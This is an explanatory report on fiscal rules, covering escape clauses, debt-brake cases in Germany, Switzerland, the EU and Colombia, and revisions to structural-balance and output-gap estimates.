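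*Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (Acalin, Martinez and Roch, 2025) identifies only six countries whose correction mechanisms specify measures in advance: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. Costa Rica's cap on spending growth tightens as debt rises, and once debt exceeds 60% of GDP, the rule also limits increases in pensions and public salaries.

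Acalin and his coauthors tested whether lenders charge these countries less. They measured the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. For each of the six countries, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries' spreads that closely matched its own in the months before parliament approved the rule. A year after approval, the median spread was about 25% lower than in the synthetic controls. The average spread in the six countries had been 3 percentage points, so this is a saving of about 0.75 points.

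To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for countries that hadn't adopted such a rule. Average effects as large as the real one appeared less than 1% of the time for most of the period. The effect was about 20% when they also matched countries on economic data, left out countries with very high spreads, or compared only with countries that had fiscal rules. It fell to about 10% when they removed the most heavily weighted country from each comparison, but the countries then matched less closely before approval. For Slovakia alone, the effect wasn't statistically significant.

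The study covers only six countries, and other things changed there at the same time. Costa Rica received IMF support from April 2020, and spreads in Cyprus were already falling before the rule passed. A government willing to write automatic pay limits into law may also be serious about its debt in other ways that lenders notice. The results are good evidence that lenders welcomed these reforms as a whole, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms bring governments back under their limits, because spreads measure what lenders expect and the study didn't estimate compliance.

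The evidence on fiscal councils is thinner. There were 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010, but fewer than 40% of countries with fiscal rules have one that monitors compliance. *Fiscal Guardrails*, by Acalin and colleagues, scores councils on their tasks, independence and communication. A council three quarters of the way up the ranking is associated with a smaller debt overshoot than one a quarter of the way up. The difference is about 1.5% of the country's average debt, or 0.9% of GDP for a country whose debt averages 60% of GDP. The same step up in the strength of the debt rule is associated with a difference of about 3.6% of GDP. Both differences are small compared with the average overshoot of 25% of GDP, and the statistical test behind them is much more lenient than usual.

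In the EU, countries that had a fiscal council before 2011 comply with fiscal rules about 20 percentage points more often than those that set one up later. But the first group includes Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, which might well have kept their debt low without a council.

Alonso and colleagues also combine legal basis, monitoring, correction mechanisms and escape clauses into a single index of how strong a country's rules are. Advanced economies with higher scores exceed their deficit limits by less, but the relationship isn't statistically significant in other countries. Because the index combines these features, it can't show which of them helps.

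### Do escape clauses weaken fiscal rules?

The share of fiscal rules with an escape clause more than doubled after 2000, and many governments are now well over their limits. Most of the evidence doesn't support blaming the clauses for the overspending. Breaches were common in the 2010s, when governments hardly used their clauses. In 2020, the pandemic led governments to suspend their rules and also pushed up their deficits, so the timing doesn't show whether one caused the other.

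Countries also choose their own rules, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. A government that already wants low debt may adopt a strict rule, and the rule then gets credit for a result the government would have achieved anyway. Other countries, including Colombia and Brazil, first adopted rules to commit themselves to cutting deficits after a crisis, which can make the rules look worse than they are. A simple comparison can't show which error is larger.

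Two studies try to avoid some of these problems, and both favour escape clauses. *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and credit markets* (Aguilera-Torres, Talbot Wright Siraqyan and Villena, 2025) followed 56 countries from 1985 to 2015. During financial crises, bank lending fell less and government borrowing costs were lower in countries with escape clauses. Governments that exceeded their limits without a legal clause got no similar benefit. This is probably because lenders are less alarmed by a deficit when the law already provided for it.

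*Flexible Boundaries* (Ulloa-Suárez, Valencia and Guerra, 2025) used synthetic controls to study countries that activated escape clauses in the financial crisis and the pandemic. It found that activation lowered both debt and spreads. The result for debt is surprising, since a clause allows more borrowing. Cheaper credit may explain part of it, and differences between the countries that used a clause and those that didn't may also contribute. In 2020 it was also hard to find a comparison country unaffected by the pandemic.

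The best case for escape clauses is the 2020 pandemic. The emergency was real and easy to verify, and no government had created it to escape a budget limit. Within a year, the number of countries with an active clause rose from almost none to 52. Without the clauses, those governments would have had to either cut spending as tax receipts collapsed or openly break their own laws. Acalin and colleagues conclude in *Fiscal Guardrails* that the added flexibility worked in the pandemic because it let governments provide support quickly.

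Governments had much more trouble ending the exceptions. The war in Ukraine gave European governments a second reason to keep the clause active, but many other governments had no date or plan for returning to their limits. It would be most useful to know whether governments whose clauses had a fixed end date and a required plan got back under their limits sooner than those whose clauses had neither. The IMF database records both features, but Alonso and colleagues don't report that comparison.

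## How exceptions were used in Germany, Switzerland, the EU and Colombia

Switzerland's exception comes with a repayment deadline, while Germany's requires a repayment plan but sets no deadline. The EU's general escape clause required neither a plan nor a deadline. Colombia announced when its exception would end but had no convincing plan for returning to its fiscal limit.

These four prominent cases are mainly useful for seeing how well a particular wording constrained a government that had a strong reason to stretch it. They can't show how often escape clauses fail, because the ones that cause trouble attract the most attention. They also can't show how much a government would have borrowed under a different clause.

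### Germany's vague clause and its replacement

From 1969, the German constitution allowed the federal government to borrow as much as it invested, and more if there was a "disturbance" of the economy's equilibrium. Burret and Feld (2013) note that the Constitutional Court clarified the clause only in 1989 and 2007, when it required the government to spell out the disturbance clearly. Even then, the judges checked only whether the government's account was plausible, and the government could usually give a plausible account when the economy was weak.

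The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called this clause "overly vague" in *The debt brake in Germany* (2011) and listed other faults. A government that used the clause had no duty to repay the extra debt. It could carry unused borrowing approved by parliament into later years, and it could borrow through special funds outside the main budget, which the limit didn't have to cover. Debt rose sharply as a share of GDP over the decades.

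In 2009, parliament replaced the old limit with the "debt brake", which caps the federal government's structural borrowing at 0.35% of GDP. An adjustment for the business cycle deals with ordinary recessions, and a separate escape clause deals with emergencies. The clause sets four conditions:

- There must be a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the government's control.
- It must substantially harm the state's finances.
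- A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must vote for the exception. A majority of those present isn't enough.
- The Bundestag must adopt a plan to repay the debt within an "appropriate" period.

These conditions contain no numbers, but they are much narrower than the old wording. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), the clause doesn't cover normal downturns, crises that were long foreseeable, or crises the state caused itself.

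The reform also had a long grace period. The federal limit took full effect in 2016 and the ban on borrowing by the states in 2020. By 2011, the Bundesbank was already complaining that the federal government had set itself very high deficit ceilings for the transition and that several states seemed to be putting off unavoidable cuts.

### The €60 billion that Germany didn't need

The Bundestag first declared an emergency under the new clause on 25 March 2020. The original 2020 budget included no net borrowing, and two supplementary budgets raised it to about €218 billion. For 2021, the Bundestag approved about €180 billion and then added €60 billion in the spring.

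During 2021 it became clear that the government wouldn't need the extra €60 billion. Early in 2022, parliament moved the permission to borrow it into the Energy and Climate Fund, a special fund for projects such as efficient buildings and low-carbon transport. The law counted the whole sum as borrowing for 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the fund would spend the money later. If the government borrowed up to a limit of €30 billion in a later year and the fund spent another €15 billion using the transferred permission, the government would take on €45 billion of new debt that year, but only €30 billion would count toward the limit.

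The government argued that the pandemic had weakened private investment, and that reliable public money for climate protection and digital technology would help the economy recover. This wasn't absurd. Investment does fall in a crisis, and the constitution doesn't limit emergency borrowing to immediate damage. But 197 opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the law, and in November 2023 the court struck it down. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), its press release on the ruling, gives three reasons, each sufficient on its own:

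- Parliament hadn't shown how the spending would help overcome the pandemic. It didn't explain why the €60 billion had gone unused or what earlier payments into the fund had achieved. The fund and its programmes also predated the pandemic.
- An emergency declaration applies to a single year, so the government can use the credit only for that year's emergency spending. If the emergency continues, parliament has to vote again.
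- Parliament changed the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended, when it could no longer guide that year's spending.

The ruling was the court's first authoritative interpretation of the debt brake, as Waldhoff notes in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*. The judges decide for themselves whether an unusual emergency exists, but they accept the amount of borrowing and the choice of measures if parliament's reasoning is plausible. Parliament doesn't have to try tax rises or spending cuts first, but it must give more detailed reasons the longer a crisis lasts and the more often it uses the clause. The court wanted to stop governments from using a suspension to fund general policies just because it "appears to present a favourable opportunity".

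This division of work makes sense because it is easy to verify that there is a pandemic but much harder to tell whether a building subsidy is a response to one. The court requires parliament to explain the connection, so the party that wants the exception does part of the checking.

The fund lost €60 billion, and the government had to find other money for commitments it had already made. The Bundestag then declared an emergency for 2023 as well. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, a commentary from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argued for returning to the debt brake so that Germany would have room to borrow in the next crisis.

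### Germany's exemptions for defence and infrastructure

In March 2025, parliament amended the constitution again. Defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the debt brake. A new special fund can borrow up to €500 billion for infrastructure and climate neutrality, and the states may run small structural deficits. The defence exemption doesn't require an emergency declaration or a repayment plan, and it has no end date.

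EconoTimes' *Germany Budget Committee Approves 2027 Plan* (2026) gives the borrowing planned for 2027, as the Bundestag's budget committee approved it two weeks before the final vote:

| Planned borrowing in 2027 | € billion | Counts towards the debt brake |
|---|---|---|
| Main budget, ordinary spending | 38.4 | Yes |
| Main budget, exempt defence and security spending | 84.6 | No |
| Infrastructure and climate fund | 57.8 | No |
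| Special fund for the armed forces | 29.6 | No |
| Total | 210.4 | |

Only about 18% of this borrowing counts towards the limit. The government will use all the room the limit allows and still comply with the debt brake, while borrowing almost as much as the €215.4 billion it borrowed in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The Bundestag approved the budget on 27 November 2026, and Euronews' *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn* (2026) reports the same total. According to OSW's *Germany* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, debt servicing costs will rise by €11.2 billion in 2027, more than the €9 billion increase in tax revenue.

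The main argument for the defence exemption is that Germany needs to rearm for many years. The government wants to raise defence spending to at least 3.5% of GDP by 2029. An emergency clause that requires yearly votes and increasingly detailed justification suits a sudden shock much better than a long programme of buying tanks and air defences. Parliament also made the change openly, with the two-thirds majorities that a constitutional amendment requires, instead of moving pandemic credit into a climate fund.

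That argument supports some special treatment for defence, but it doesn't require a permanent exemption. SRzG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, accepts unlimited borrowing for defence during an acute threat but wants the exemption removed when conditions return to normal. An exemption also gives governments an incentive to reclassify ordinary spending as exempt, or to pay for ordinary projects through a special fund.

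Further reform is uncertain. A government commission on the debt brake couldn't agree and was expected to give the finance minister three different proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). The governing parties also disagree, as Lausitzer Rundschau's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) reports.

### Switzerland's repayment account

Switzerland caps federal spending rather than federal borrowing. According to *The Swiss Debt Brake*, the ceiling equals revenue multiplied by the ratio of trend output to actual output. If revenue is CHF 80 billion and trend output is 1% above actual output, the government may spend CHF 80.8 billion. In a boom the ceiling is below revenue, so the government has to run a surplus.

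Switzerland's parliament can raise the spending ceiling for exceptional needs by a qualified majority. The government records this extraordinary spending in a separate amortisation account and normally has six years to pay off the balance, according to economiesuisse's *Debt reduction is necessary and possible*.

Suppose revenue is CHF 80 billion every year, the economy stays on trend, and a flood requires CHF 6 billion of extraordinary spending. The government spends 86 billion that year, and the account stands at minus 6 billion. Over the next six years it spends 79 billion a year, and each year's surplus of 1 billion reduces the shortfall until it reaches zero. Total spending over the seven years equals total revenue. If parliament extended the deadline to twelve years, the government could spend 79.5 billion a year. A second flood that cost 2 billion in the third year of repayment would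 use up that year's surplus and the next year's.

During the pandemic, the Swiss federal government quickly made about CHF 30 billion available. To repay that within the six-year deadline, it would have needed surpluses of CHF 5 billion a year, about 6% of its revenue. Swissinfo reported that the government instead proposed a deadline of 2035, with another four years possible in special circumstances. The government expected to raise about CHF 1.3 billion a year from the central bank's profits and CHF 1 billion from unspent budgets and surpluses, without spending cuts or tax rises. Parliament extended the deadline to 2035.

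Repayment has been slow. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration puts the account at minus CHF 27.2 billion at the end of 2023 and minus CHF 26.8 billion a year later. According to the administration's 2024 budget figures, the government credited a structural surplus of CHF 1.3 billion to the account but also ran an extraordinary deficit of CHF 0.9 billion, so new exceptions offset more than two thirds of the repayment. To clear the account by 2035, Switzerland needs to reduce the shortfall by about CHF 2.4 billion a year from 2025, nearly six times the net reduction in 2024.

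The government has a reasonable defence. Its debt is low, at around 30% of GDP, and had been falling for years before the pandemic. It had also built up a credit of CHF 20 billion in a second account, which records how far ordinary spending differs from the ceiling. Steep cuts to meet the six-year deadline would have done more harm than the debt.

Switzerland expects 2027 to be its first year in seven without extraordinary financing needs, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake*. The government had treated part of the cost of people seeking protection from the war in Ukraine as extraordinary, including CHF 470 million in the 2026 budget. From 2027 the whole cost falls under the ordinary ceiling, even though many of those people will still be in Switzerland. Switzerland is therefore treating a lasting need as an ordinary expense, the opposite of what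 Germany did with defence.

### The EU's flexibility clauses

The EU's rules required countries to improve their structural balance by an average of 0.5% of GDP a year until they reached a medium-term target. In January 2015, the European Commission published guidance on applying this requirement, including a matrix that set smaller improvements for countries in bad economic times. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)335* (2018) describes one clause that allowed for structural reforms and another that allowed for national investment co-financed by the EU. The Commission introduced the matrix and both clauses without changing the underlying regulation.

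A country with a structural deficit of 2.5% of GDP and a target of 0.5% would take four years to reach the target at the normal pace. If the matrix halved the required yearly improvement to 0.25% of GDP, the country would take eight. With the 0.5% margin for broad compliance added, its structural deficit could even grow by 0.25% of GDP in a given year without a formal breach. The reform and investment clauses could lower the requirement further.

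The European Court of Auditors' *Is the main objective of the preventive arm* (2018) found that the matrix, the allowed deviations and the flexibility clauses "cumulatively erode" the target of 0.5% a year, and that this kept countries from reaching their medium-term targets within a reasonable time. Its press release, *Preventive arm of Stability and Growth pact* (2018), adds that the Commission used its discretion extensively to reduce the required improvements, in its general guidance and in decisions on individual countries.

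The European Commission (2018) defended the guidance in its own review, which found that adjusting the requirements to the business cycle had been effective. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament went further, arguing in the S&D Group's *Udo Bullmann and Pervenche Berès* that the flexibility had been essential in fighting the economic and social crisis. They also rejected similar criticism from the European Fiscal Board. They may be right that faster cuts would have hurt countries that were still recovering. The auditors' finding doesn't settle that question, since they compared the allowances with the target in the regulation. But it matters for any rule with several exceptions, because each allowance was modest and had a sensible purpose, yet nobody had limited their total.

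### The EU's escape clauses after 2020

The general escape clause applies to all members at once. The Commission and the member states' finance ministers can activate it in a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. When they did so in March 2020, they set no end date, and countries had no duty to make up for the extra deficits later.

In 2021, the Commission said its main test for ending the suspension would be whether the EU economy had regained its size of late 2019. The economy did so before the end of 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission proposed keeping the clause active through 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, high energy prices and supply problems. The EU therefore relied on a suspension adopted for one emergency to respond to another, although the new reasons were serious and the war was beyond any member's control. The German court's reading of the debt brake would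 have required a new vote and new reasons each year.

A 2024 reform added a national escape clause. A country can request it when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its budget. The Commission makes a recommendation, and the finance ministers then decide. They have to set a time limit, which they can extend by up to a year at a time. In March 2025, the Commission invited all members to use the clause for defence. A country could exceed its spending limit by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028 if it used the money to increase defence spending. By October 2025, 16 of the 27 members were using the clause, including Germany and Poland but not France, Italy or Spain.

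The case for using the clause is that Russia's war threatens several members at once and that waiting for room in ordinary budgets would take too long. Its cap and end date also make it much tighter than Germany's defence exemption. The difficulty will come after 2028, because a larger army costs money every year. Germany's Stability Council, a body of federal and state ministers that monitors public budgets, has already examined a further extension. In a paper that the Bundestag published, the council estimated that Germany's deficit could reach 4.75% of GDP in 2026 and would be 3.75% in 2029. Even with the clause, and assuming an extension for 2029, it expected Germany to exceed the EU's 3% limit in 2026 and 2027.

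### Colombia's three-year suspension

Colombia adopted its fiscal rule in 2011 and reformed it in 2021, according to a lawsuit about the escape clause (Ospina, 2025). The rule limits the central government's structural deficit. Its escape clause covers extraordinary events such as natural disasters, social crises or economic emergencies, according to El Heraldo's *El Confis por medio de una cláusula de escape habría suspendido* (2025). The government's own fiscal policy council, CONFIS, which the finance minister chairs, decides whether to activate the clause.

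The independent fiscal council, known by its Spanish initials CARF, can only advise. According to CARF's *Análisis Técnico del Marco Fiscal de Mediano Plazo 2025* (2025), the law requires it to give CONFIS an opinion before a decision, comment in public and monitor how the government uses the clause.

Before the suspension, Colombia's deficit had risen from 4.3% of GDP in 2023 to 6.8% in 2024, and CARF found that the government had broken the rule, Meridiano 70 reports. The government claimed that it had complied, because it classified 31.9 trillion pesos as one-off transactions, which the structural deficit excludes. CONFIS had approved this classification in December 2024, but CARF hadn't endorsed it and said its validity would depend on whether the effects proved temporary over the next two years. Colombia therefore tried to solve its problem by changing how it measured the deficit before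 it turned to the escape clause.

In June 2025, CONFIS suspended the rule for three years. CARF had given an unfavourable, non-binding opinion, according to news summaries on Ground News. Later that month, CARF's *La estrategia fiscal propuesta en el Marco Fiscal de Mediano Plazo 2025* (2025) concluded that the government's plan needed further effort to stabilise the debt and return to the rule.

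IEPRI, a research institute at Colombia's National University, reports that CARF warned a return to balance would have required an adjustment of about 52 trillion pesos. That is roughly 3% of GDP, and finding it within a few months would have required deep cuts. An adviser at a state regulator told IEPRI that Colombia had already lost credibility in 2024, when it missed its revenue target. On this view, the suspension acknowledged a problem that lenders could already see. A gradual return is a reasonable aim, but an exception for that purpose needs a convincing plan, and CARF didn't find the government's plan convincing.

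The result so far is poor. By January 2026, about seven months into the suspension, CARF was already giving an opinion on a change to the clause's parameters (CARF, *Informe al Congreso*, 2026). In June 2026, it judged that the government's new targets would be hard to reach (CARF, *El Marco Fiscal de Mediano Plazo 2026 presenta un escenario fiscal*, 2026). It thought the government had overestimated revenue, substantially underestimated spending and been optimistic about debt. The targets also depended on measures and reforms that nobody had yet drafted, which left the next government to carry them out and end the exception.

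### Three routes of erosion

An exception can weaken a limit if its trigger is vague, governments keep extending it, or it becomes permanent. These problems have different remedies, so a clause that prevents one may not prevent the others.

A vague trigger lets a government invoke an exception without a real emergency. Germany's old clause had this weakness, and so does Colombia's. Colombia's main problem in June 2025 was its own budget, and the German debt brake doesn't allow emergency borrowing for a crisis the state caused itself. But clearer wording alone wouldn't have been enough. Germany's newer clause stopped the €60 billion transfer because opposition members could challenge the law in court and the judges could void it. In Colombia, the fiscal council, CARF, reached an unfavourable conclusion, but no one had to act on it and the government went ahead anyway. This differs from the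 economic models, where the most damage comes from an auditor who confirms false claims.

Extensions are harder to prevent, since they usually begin with a real emergency. The EU had good reasons to suspend its rules in 2020 and fairly good ones to continue in 2022. Germany and Switzerland still allow delay but make it visible. Germany requires a new vote each year, with better reasons each time. Switzerland lets the exception end but keeps a public record of what the government still owes. From that record, anyone could work out how much easier repayment became when parliament moved the deadline to 2035, and could see in 2024 that new exceptions had cancelled most of the progress.

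None of these safeguards apply to permanent exemptions. A court has no emergency to check, there is no suspension to renew, and the government can comply with the limit while its total debt grows quickly. Strict control of temporary exceptions may even make permanent ones more attractive. Germany exempted defence and created the infrastructure fund only 16 months after the court had barred the use of old emergency credit, although the ruling may have had little to do with it, since the war in Ukraine was a strong reason to act in any case. Drafters who want a tight escape clause should still expect pressure to exempt whole categories, and should decide in advance how large an exempt category may become and when it must come back for a vote.

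## Studies of revised estimates: the structural budget balance

Before Colombia suspended its fiscal rule, the government tried to comply by classifying part of its deficit as temporary. A measured deficit can also change unintentionally. Many fiscal rules limit the structural balance, which excludes the estimated effect of the business cycle, and economists often revise that estimate for years afterwards. The revisions are often as large as the yearly improvements in the structural balance the EU used to require. Researchers disagree about what causes the revisions and whether they led governments to make bad decisions.

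### From the actual balance to the structural balance

The formula is:

Structural balance = actual balance − (sensitivity × output gap) − one-off items

All the balances are percentages of GDP, and a deficit is a negative balance. The output gap is negative when the economy produces less than it sustainably could. The sensitivity is how many percentage points the budget balance improves when the output gap rises by one point. *Cyclical adjustment in fiscal rules* (Kempkes, 2012) used sensitivities from 0.38 for Ireland to 0.59 for Denmark, with an EU average of 0.48. One-off items include the cost of rescuing banks and the proceeds of a tax amnesty. The European Commission counts only items worth at least 0.1% of GDP, according to *Real-time analysis of the revisions to the structural position of public finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021), a study from Spain's central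 bank.

Suppose a government has a deficit of 3% of GDP and no one-off items, the sensitivity is 0.5, and economists estimate the output gap at −2%. The weak economy then accounts for 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point of the deficit, and the structural deficit is 2%. If economists later conclude that the gap was zero, the structural deficit for that year becomes 3% without any change in policy.

### How economists estimate potential output

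Carnazza and Tomasone (2025), in *A time-varying approach to assessing fiscal cyclicality*, describe how the Commission estimates potential output, the sustainable level against which it measures the output gap. The estimate combines the labour available, the stock of machines and buildings, and the trend in productivity. The labour figure depends on an estimate of the NAWRU, the unemployment rate at which wage growth would stay stable. If economists put this rate at 10% instead of 7%, they assume the economy could employ fewer of the unemployed, so their estimate of potential output is lower.

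Estimates of this rate have followed actual unemployment closely. *Why structural balances should be scrapped from EU fiscal rules*, by Zsolt Darvas, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives Latvia as an example. In 2007, Latvian wages were growing by more than 30% a year and unemployment was 6.1%. The Commission nevertheless put the NAWRU at about the same level and expected it to fall to 3.7% by 2011. After a deep recession pushed unemployment to 19.5%, the Commission projected that the NAWRU would reach 22.2% by 2014.

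The latest years are the hardest to estimate because a trend depends on later years as well as earlier ones. Suppose an economist estimates potential output as the average of last year's, this year's and next year's output. Output was 100 last year and is 103 this year, and the forecast for next year is 106, so the average is 103 and this year's gap is zero. If a recession then reduces next year's output to 100, the average falls to 101 and this year's gap becomes about +2%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the later recession lowers the estimate of this year's structural balance by one percentage point.

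The Commission's method is much more elaborate, but it also extends the data with two years of forecasts and three years of projections. *When the future changes the past* (Darvas, Bruegel, 2021) shows how the pandemic changed estimates for 2018. The Commission estimated France's structural deficit for that year at 2.67% of potential output in November 2019 and at 3.11% a year later, although statisticians had meanwhile lowered the actual deficit from 2.53% to 2.29% of GDP. France had tightened its budget slightly since 2014 according to the earlier figures, but had loosened it according to the later ones. The IMF hardly changed its 2018 estimates for the nine countries Darvas compared, probably because it treated the lockdowns as a temporary loss of potential output.

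*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) is the best-known test of early estimates. It applied eight standard methods to the US data available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997 and compared the results with estimates from data published in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. With five of the eight methods, the early estimate had the opposite sign from the final one more than 40% of the time, showing a weak economy where the final estimate showed a strong one, or the reverse.

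To find the cause, Orphanides and van Norden repeated the exercise with the final data but cut the series off at each quarter, as if the statistics had been right from the start. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from the lack of data on later quarters. Adding data on inflation, which should help show whether an economy is overheating, didn't make the estimates more reliable. The published version, *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), reaches the same conclusions.

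### How large the revisions are

Darvas's *Uncertainty over output gap and structural-balance estimates remains elevated* (Bruegel, 2019) found that the typical estimate of an EU country's structural balance changes by about 0.5% of GDP within a year. The EU's rules normally required a country to improve its structural balance by the same amount each year. If a country first appears to have made exactly this improvement, and revisions follow a bell curve around zero with an average size of 0.5% of GDP, there is about a one in five chance that the next estimate will show no improvement. There was therefore a sound statistical reason for the EU's tolerance margin of 0.5% of GDP, even though governments learned to use it as extra room in their budgets.

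Institutions also disagree about the same year. Darvas gives these estimates for Italy in 2018, as percentages of GDP:

| Institution | Output gap | Structural balance |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| IMF | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| OECD | about −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Italian government | about −1.5 | −1.4 |

Italy's target was a structural balance of zero. At the normal pace of 0.5% of GDP a year, Italy would have needed more than four years to reach it by the Commission's estimate and less than three by the OECD's. Such differences are common. Across 18 countries, the highest and lowest estimates from the three international institutions typically differ by about 1.7% of GDP for the output gap and 1% for the structural balance.

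Kempkes, an economist at the Bundesbank, found that these errors did not cancel out over time. He compared the output gaps that the EU, the IMF and the OECD had estimated for 15 EU countries with their estimates in autumn 2011. The OECD series began in 1996 and the others a few years later. In the autumn before each budget year, when the German parliament adopts its budget, the institutions estimated gaps that were on average 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points too negative. A fiscal rule that relied on these estimates would have allowed deficits about 0.5% of GDP too large every year. Over eight years, that adds about 4% of GDP to a country's debt, before interest.

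The bias was widespread but not universal. For Italy and Portugal, the OECD's estimated output gaps were more than two percentage points too negative, which would have allowed excess borrowing of about 1% of GDP each year. For Greece, the OECD's error went the other way. Kempkes found similar results when he used only the years up to 2002, so the financial crisis doesn't explain the bias. His later article, *Cyclical Adjustment in Fiscal Rules* (2014), extended the OECD data back to 1989 and again found a strong bias in the same direction.

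### Ordinary data or potential output?

The obvious explanation for such a bias is that nobody can observe potential output. Burriel and colleagues found that this explains less of it than economists had assumed. They took the Commission's first estimate of each year's structural balance, published the following spring, and compared it with the estimate from autumn 2020. Their sample covers 14 EU countries and the United Kingdom from 2003 to 2015. On average, the Commission later lowered the structural balance by 0.55% of GDP, which breaks down as follows:

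| Source of the revision | Effect on the structural balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Revised budget figures | −0.27 |
| Revised actual GDP | −0.27 |
| Revised potential GDP | −0.09 |
| Other changes | +0.08 |
| Total | −0.55 |

About half of the average revision came from the budget figures, because some governments, especially those of Greece and Portugal, had larger deficits than first reported. Most of the rest came from findings that economies had grown faster than statisticians first thought. This meant that more of the tax revenue had come from the boom, so the underlying budgets were weaker.

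This seems to contradict Orphanides and van Norden, who found that data revisions were a secondary problem. Much of the difference arises because the studies asked different questions. Burriel and colleagues also found large errors in potential output, especially around 2007 and 2014, when the economy was changing direction. The Commission overestimated potential output near the end of the boom and underestimated it near the end of the slump, so the errors roughly cancelled out over the whole period and contribute little to the average. They could still mislead a government badly in a particular year. Orphanides and van Norden measured the size of errors as well as their average, and they didn't study revisions to budget figures.

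The results also depend on which estimates a study starts from. Kempkes used estimates made before or during the budget year, which contain forecasts. Burriel and colleagues used estimates made after the year was over, when the Commission had already corrected many forecasting errors. They argue that this matters little, because EU recommendations rest mainly on a country's underlying position, which rarely changes abruptly. But a parliament has to pass its budget before the year begins, so Kempkes's comparison is more relevant to a rule that limits planned borrowing.

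The revisions also differ between periods. The average was −1.29% of GDP for 2003 to 2007 and −0.09% for 2008 to 2015. Upward and downward revisions offset each other in an average, so the second figure doesn't show that the estimates had become accurate. Darvas measured the size of revisions regardless of direction and found that they were typically 0.5% of GDP in the years after the crisis. Over the whole period that Burriel and colleagues studied, the Commission lowered a quarter of its first estimates by more than 1.1% of GDP.

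Another reason for caution about the small figure is that the estimates Burriel and colleagues treat as final come from autumn 2020, when the pandemic was changing the Commission's view of earlier years. This effect was probably weaker for 2008 to 2015 than for 2018, but another set of estimates might have given a somewhat different average.

In a single country, the unobservable part can still account for most of the revision, as it did in Spain. Spain's original budget figures were roughly right. They showed a surplus of 2.2% of GDP in 2007, and the Commission first estimated the output gap at −0.4%, so the whole surplus appeared to be structural. The Commission later lowered its estimate of Spain's potential output in 2007 by 3.9% of GDP. With a sensitivity of about 0.5, this reduces the structural balance by nearly 2% of GDP, so the boom accounted for most of the surplus. The Spanish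 government believed it had room to borrow, and responded to the financial crisis with tax rebates of €400 per taxpayer and a fund for local investment. By 2009 it had a deficit of more than 10% of GDP.

### Did the estimates make recessions worse?

Overestimating potential output in a boom makes a budget look healthier than it is, while in a recession economists may lower their estimate of potential output too quickly. Darvas cites research by the economist Antonio Fatás, which found that from 2010 to 2014 a 1% surprise in GDP led to an immediate change of 0.65% to 0.85% in estimated potential output. If GDP turns out 4% lower than expected and economists lower potential output by 3%, an output gap that was zero becomes about −1% instead of −4%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the structural deficit then looks 1.5% of GDP larger than if they had left potential output unchanged, and the rule requires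 spending cuts or tax rises in the middle of a recession.

Carnazza and Tomasone tested whether EU rules had this effect in ten euro countries. They estimated, for each country and year, whether governments tightened their budgets when the economy was weak, and related the results to an index of how strict each country's fiscal rules were. In Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, stricter rules were associated with much more tightening in bad times and loosening in good times when the study used the NAWRU estimates available at the time, but had little effect when it used later estimates. In the other six countries, including Germany and France, the effect was neutral or slightly stabilising.

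The result fits the mechanism, since unemployment rose and fell much more sharply in the four southern countries, but it isn't conclusive. Carnazza and Tomasone put the old NAWRU figures into a calculation that otherwise uses 2024 data, so their output gaps aren't the ones governments saw. An error in the output gap also enters their measure of the budget with the opposite sign, which can make policy look more harmful than it was. And the rules became stricter around the time of the debt crisis, when lenders were also pressing these countries to cut their deficits.

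Burriel and colleagues, by contrast, found no general pattern of large revisions for 2009 to 2013, so in their view mismeasurement doesn't explain the spending cuts. Among the five countries that made the deepest cuts, the Commission later raised its estimates only for Greece and Spain, by about 1% of GDP. Their structural deficits in 2009 had been 14.6% and 8.7% of GDP.

Fatás answers that if spending cuts leave people unemployed for so long that they lose skills, the cuts lower potential output permanently. The early, pessimistic estimate then looks correct later, but only because governments acted on it. Burriel and colleagues reply that such damage would have to be very large to explain the estimates ten years later. Revision data can't settle this, because nobody observes potential output, just as nobody directly observes everything an AI model can do. A later estimate uses more information,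 but it is still an estimate. The case that bad estimates led governments to save too little before 2008 is considerably stronger than the case that they caused the cuts afterwards.

### Honest error, optimism and changes of method

A large revision alone isn't a sign of bad faith. Orphanides and van Norden tested mechanical methods, with no minister or forecaster adjusting the results, and the errors were still as large as the output gap itself. An honest estimator who lacks information about the future will often be wrong, though not always in the same direction.

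Kempkes found errors mostly in one direction, as optimistic forecasting would produce. He traced at least part of the bias to economic forecasts, because it disappeared when he applied a simple statistical trend to final data without any forecasts. If forecasters keep expecting more growth than occurs, they overestimate potential output, and the current economy looks weak by comparison. This could still be an honest mistake, since the IMF and the OECD don't have a budget to defend and may just have been slow to accept that European growth had declined.

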